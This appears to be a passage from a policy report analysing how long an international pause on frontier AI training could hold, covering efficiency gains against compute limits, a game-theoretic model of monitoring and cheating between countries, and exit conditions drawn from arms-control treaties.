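| 1.8-fold | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 10.5 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate, rounded | 5.7 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 4.5 |
| 5.3-fold | High end of Ho and colleagues' range | 3.7 |
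| 6-fold | Assumed fast case | 3.5 |

These rates come from years when researchers worked freely and built ever larger models, and a halt would change both conditions. The transformer's advantage grows with a model's size, so small models gained much less. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved their efficiency only about 8-fold. If efficiency had improved just 8-fold from 2012 to 2023, it would have grown 1.2-fold a year, and at that rate the limit would take 33 years to lose its effect.

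That figure is probably too reassuring for a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training runs of that size were among the largest in the world in 2021, so developers under the limit could already use most of the transformer's advantage. But they could not get the further gains that appear only in larger models, and they would have trouble finding new methods that depend on such models. Restricting the research would also make the limit last longer. If efficiency tripled every two years instead of every year, the limit would last 11.3 years instead of 5.7.

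States could instead lower the limit as methods improved, but this would make enforcement harder. If methods became three times as efficient each year, states would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP after five years to keep models from becoming more capable. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft treaty leaves unregistered, could do a run of that size in about a week.

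### A model of how long a pause can hold

Growing computing power could also undermine the agreement by giving each side less time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, with copying at first accounting for 81 percent of its progress. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it would have less to copy as the gap narrowed.

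In the main example, both countries agree to a 36-month pause in making AI more capable, while safety research continues. Their computing power still doubles every six months. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years, because it would then have much more computing power. The visible gap between the countries would be the same in both cases.

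At each review date the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two countries race openly. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If monitoring exposes a cheater in time, the other country resumes development and both race. Otherwise the cheater gets the full benefit of its breakout.

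Gan sets the value of cooperation before monitoring costs at 2.5, an open race at 1 and an undetected breakout at 3.2. If p is the chance of timely detection, a country will comply when

2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

so p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. This is the earlier compliance inequality with no penalty beyond a return to the race. If monitoring exposes cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of at least one discovery in w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. To reach 0.32, m × w must be about 0.383. A shorter response time therefore requires more monitoring.

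Monitoring that makes m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. The follower's catch-up time must then be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs | Better than a race, worth 1? |
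|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement could last until month 25.5 if the countries also verified that the follower was doing as much safety research as the leader, which would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to month 31.8. The model no longer applies at that point, because the remaining pause is shorter than the follower's catch-up time and a cheater could not finish before the scheduled restart. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as the starting point, would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

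These dates illustrate how the conditions interact and are not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence of their true values, and small changes in the assumptions can greatly alter the results. If a country needed two months to restart after discovering cheating, cooperation could last only until month 10.9. Cooperation could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much, or if the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research.

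The payoffs also assume milder risks than the scenario behind the rest of Gan's model, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Under that scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not deter anyone. Cooperation could hold only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less dangerous, until month 10.4.

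Other simplifications make the example too optimistic. The model has no false alarms, and its inspections cost money but reveal no military secrets, although Coe and Vaynman consider the exposure of secrets a major reason that agreements fail. One assumption makes the example too pessimistic. The model treats being overtaken as a serious loss even if it is temporary, but in the example a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

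Much of the problem comes from letting computing power grow during the pause. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If it did not grow at all, the follower's catch-up time would stay constant. A treaty that also limited the production of training chips could therefore last longer than one that only barred their owners from using them.

### Exit conditions and the START treaty

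*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares the ways in which an agreement could relax its limit on training or end altogether. None of the treaties it reviews contains a test for deciding that its purpose has been achieved. They mostly specify how long they last or how a member may leave. The paper grades seven possible conditions by whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell that they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave to states (sovereignty), and how well they have worked before (precedent):

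| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
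| Leaving the conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. There might be no incidents only because the permitted models were weak. Their absence could also be hard to verify, since someone who wanted to prolong the halt could stage an incident. Progress in safety tracks the danger best, but experts disagree on how much would be enough.

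The closest precedent may be the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. It combined detailed technical limits on nuclear weapons with inspections. It lasted 15 years, and the parties could extend it by five years at a time. Either party could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. START expired in December 2009 before its successor, New START, was ready, so inspections stopped until 2011.

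New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed to the extension in early 2021, days before the treaty would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. A fixed term brings states back to negotiate, but it can also end a useful agreement because relations are poor when it expires.

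A treaty of unlimited duration can also end if its members are allowed to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but in December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states.

For AI, the paper recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, much as governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added binding rules in the Montreal Protocol two years later. If members accepted no conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The paper bases this period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, about four months, so that members could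 respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

The plan is more realistic than asking negotiators to settle now what would make superintelligence safe. But the halt ends if the members cannot agree, which favours anyone who wants to resume. Five years may also be too long to keep the limit fixed. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would after five years allow the equivalent of 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about half of Grok 4's training run. In Gan's main example, the countries would have returned to racing more than three years before the five years were up.

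### The jump when a halt ends

A state that expects a halt to end can prepare while still obeying it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, which ended the treaty in December 1936. Japan's navy had already begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size, and started building it in November 1937. AI developers who expected a halt to expire could similarly stockpile chips, build data centres and plan large training runs.

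Suppose that the computing power available for training grew tenfold during a five-year halt and that efficiency still tripled each year. The first unrestricted training run could then be equivalent to one 2,430 times as large as any before the halt. Developers would skip the intermediate models in which they might have noticed new dangers. A long halt could reduce this jump by slowing investment in chips, but companies confident of an early restart would have reason to keep buying them.

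The benefit of a halt also depends on what the countries do afterwards. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent in a race to 7 percent if the first country to finish can prevent a disaster caused by the other's AI. If the other country's development continues and remains dangerous, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

One way to avoid a jump is to raise the limit gradually, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* envisages. Tripling a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP every six months would bring it to the scale of Grok 4 in 2.8 years. But if efficiency also tripled each year, the effective size of the largest permitted run would grow 27-fold a year, which is faster than growth before any halt. Epoch AI has estimated that leading training runs were then growing four- to fivefold a year, or 12- to 15-fold after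 the same adjustment for efficiency. Tripling the limit once a year would keep effective growth to ninefold a year, but the limit would take 5.7 years to reach the scale of Grok 4, and the parties would have to keep cooperating throughout.
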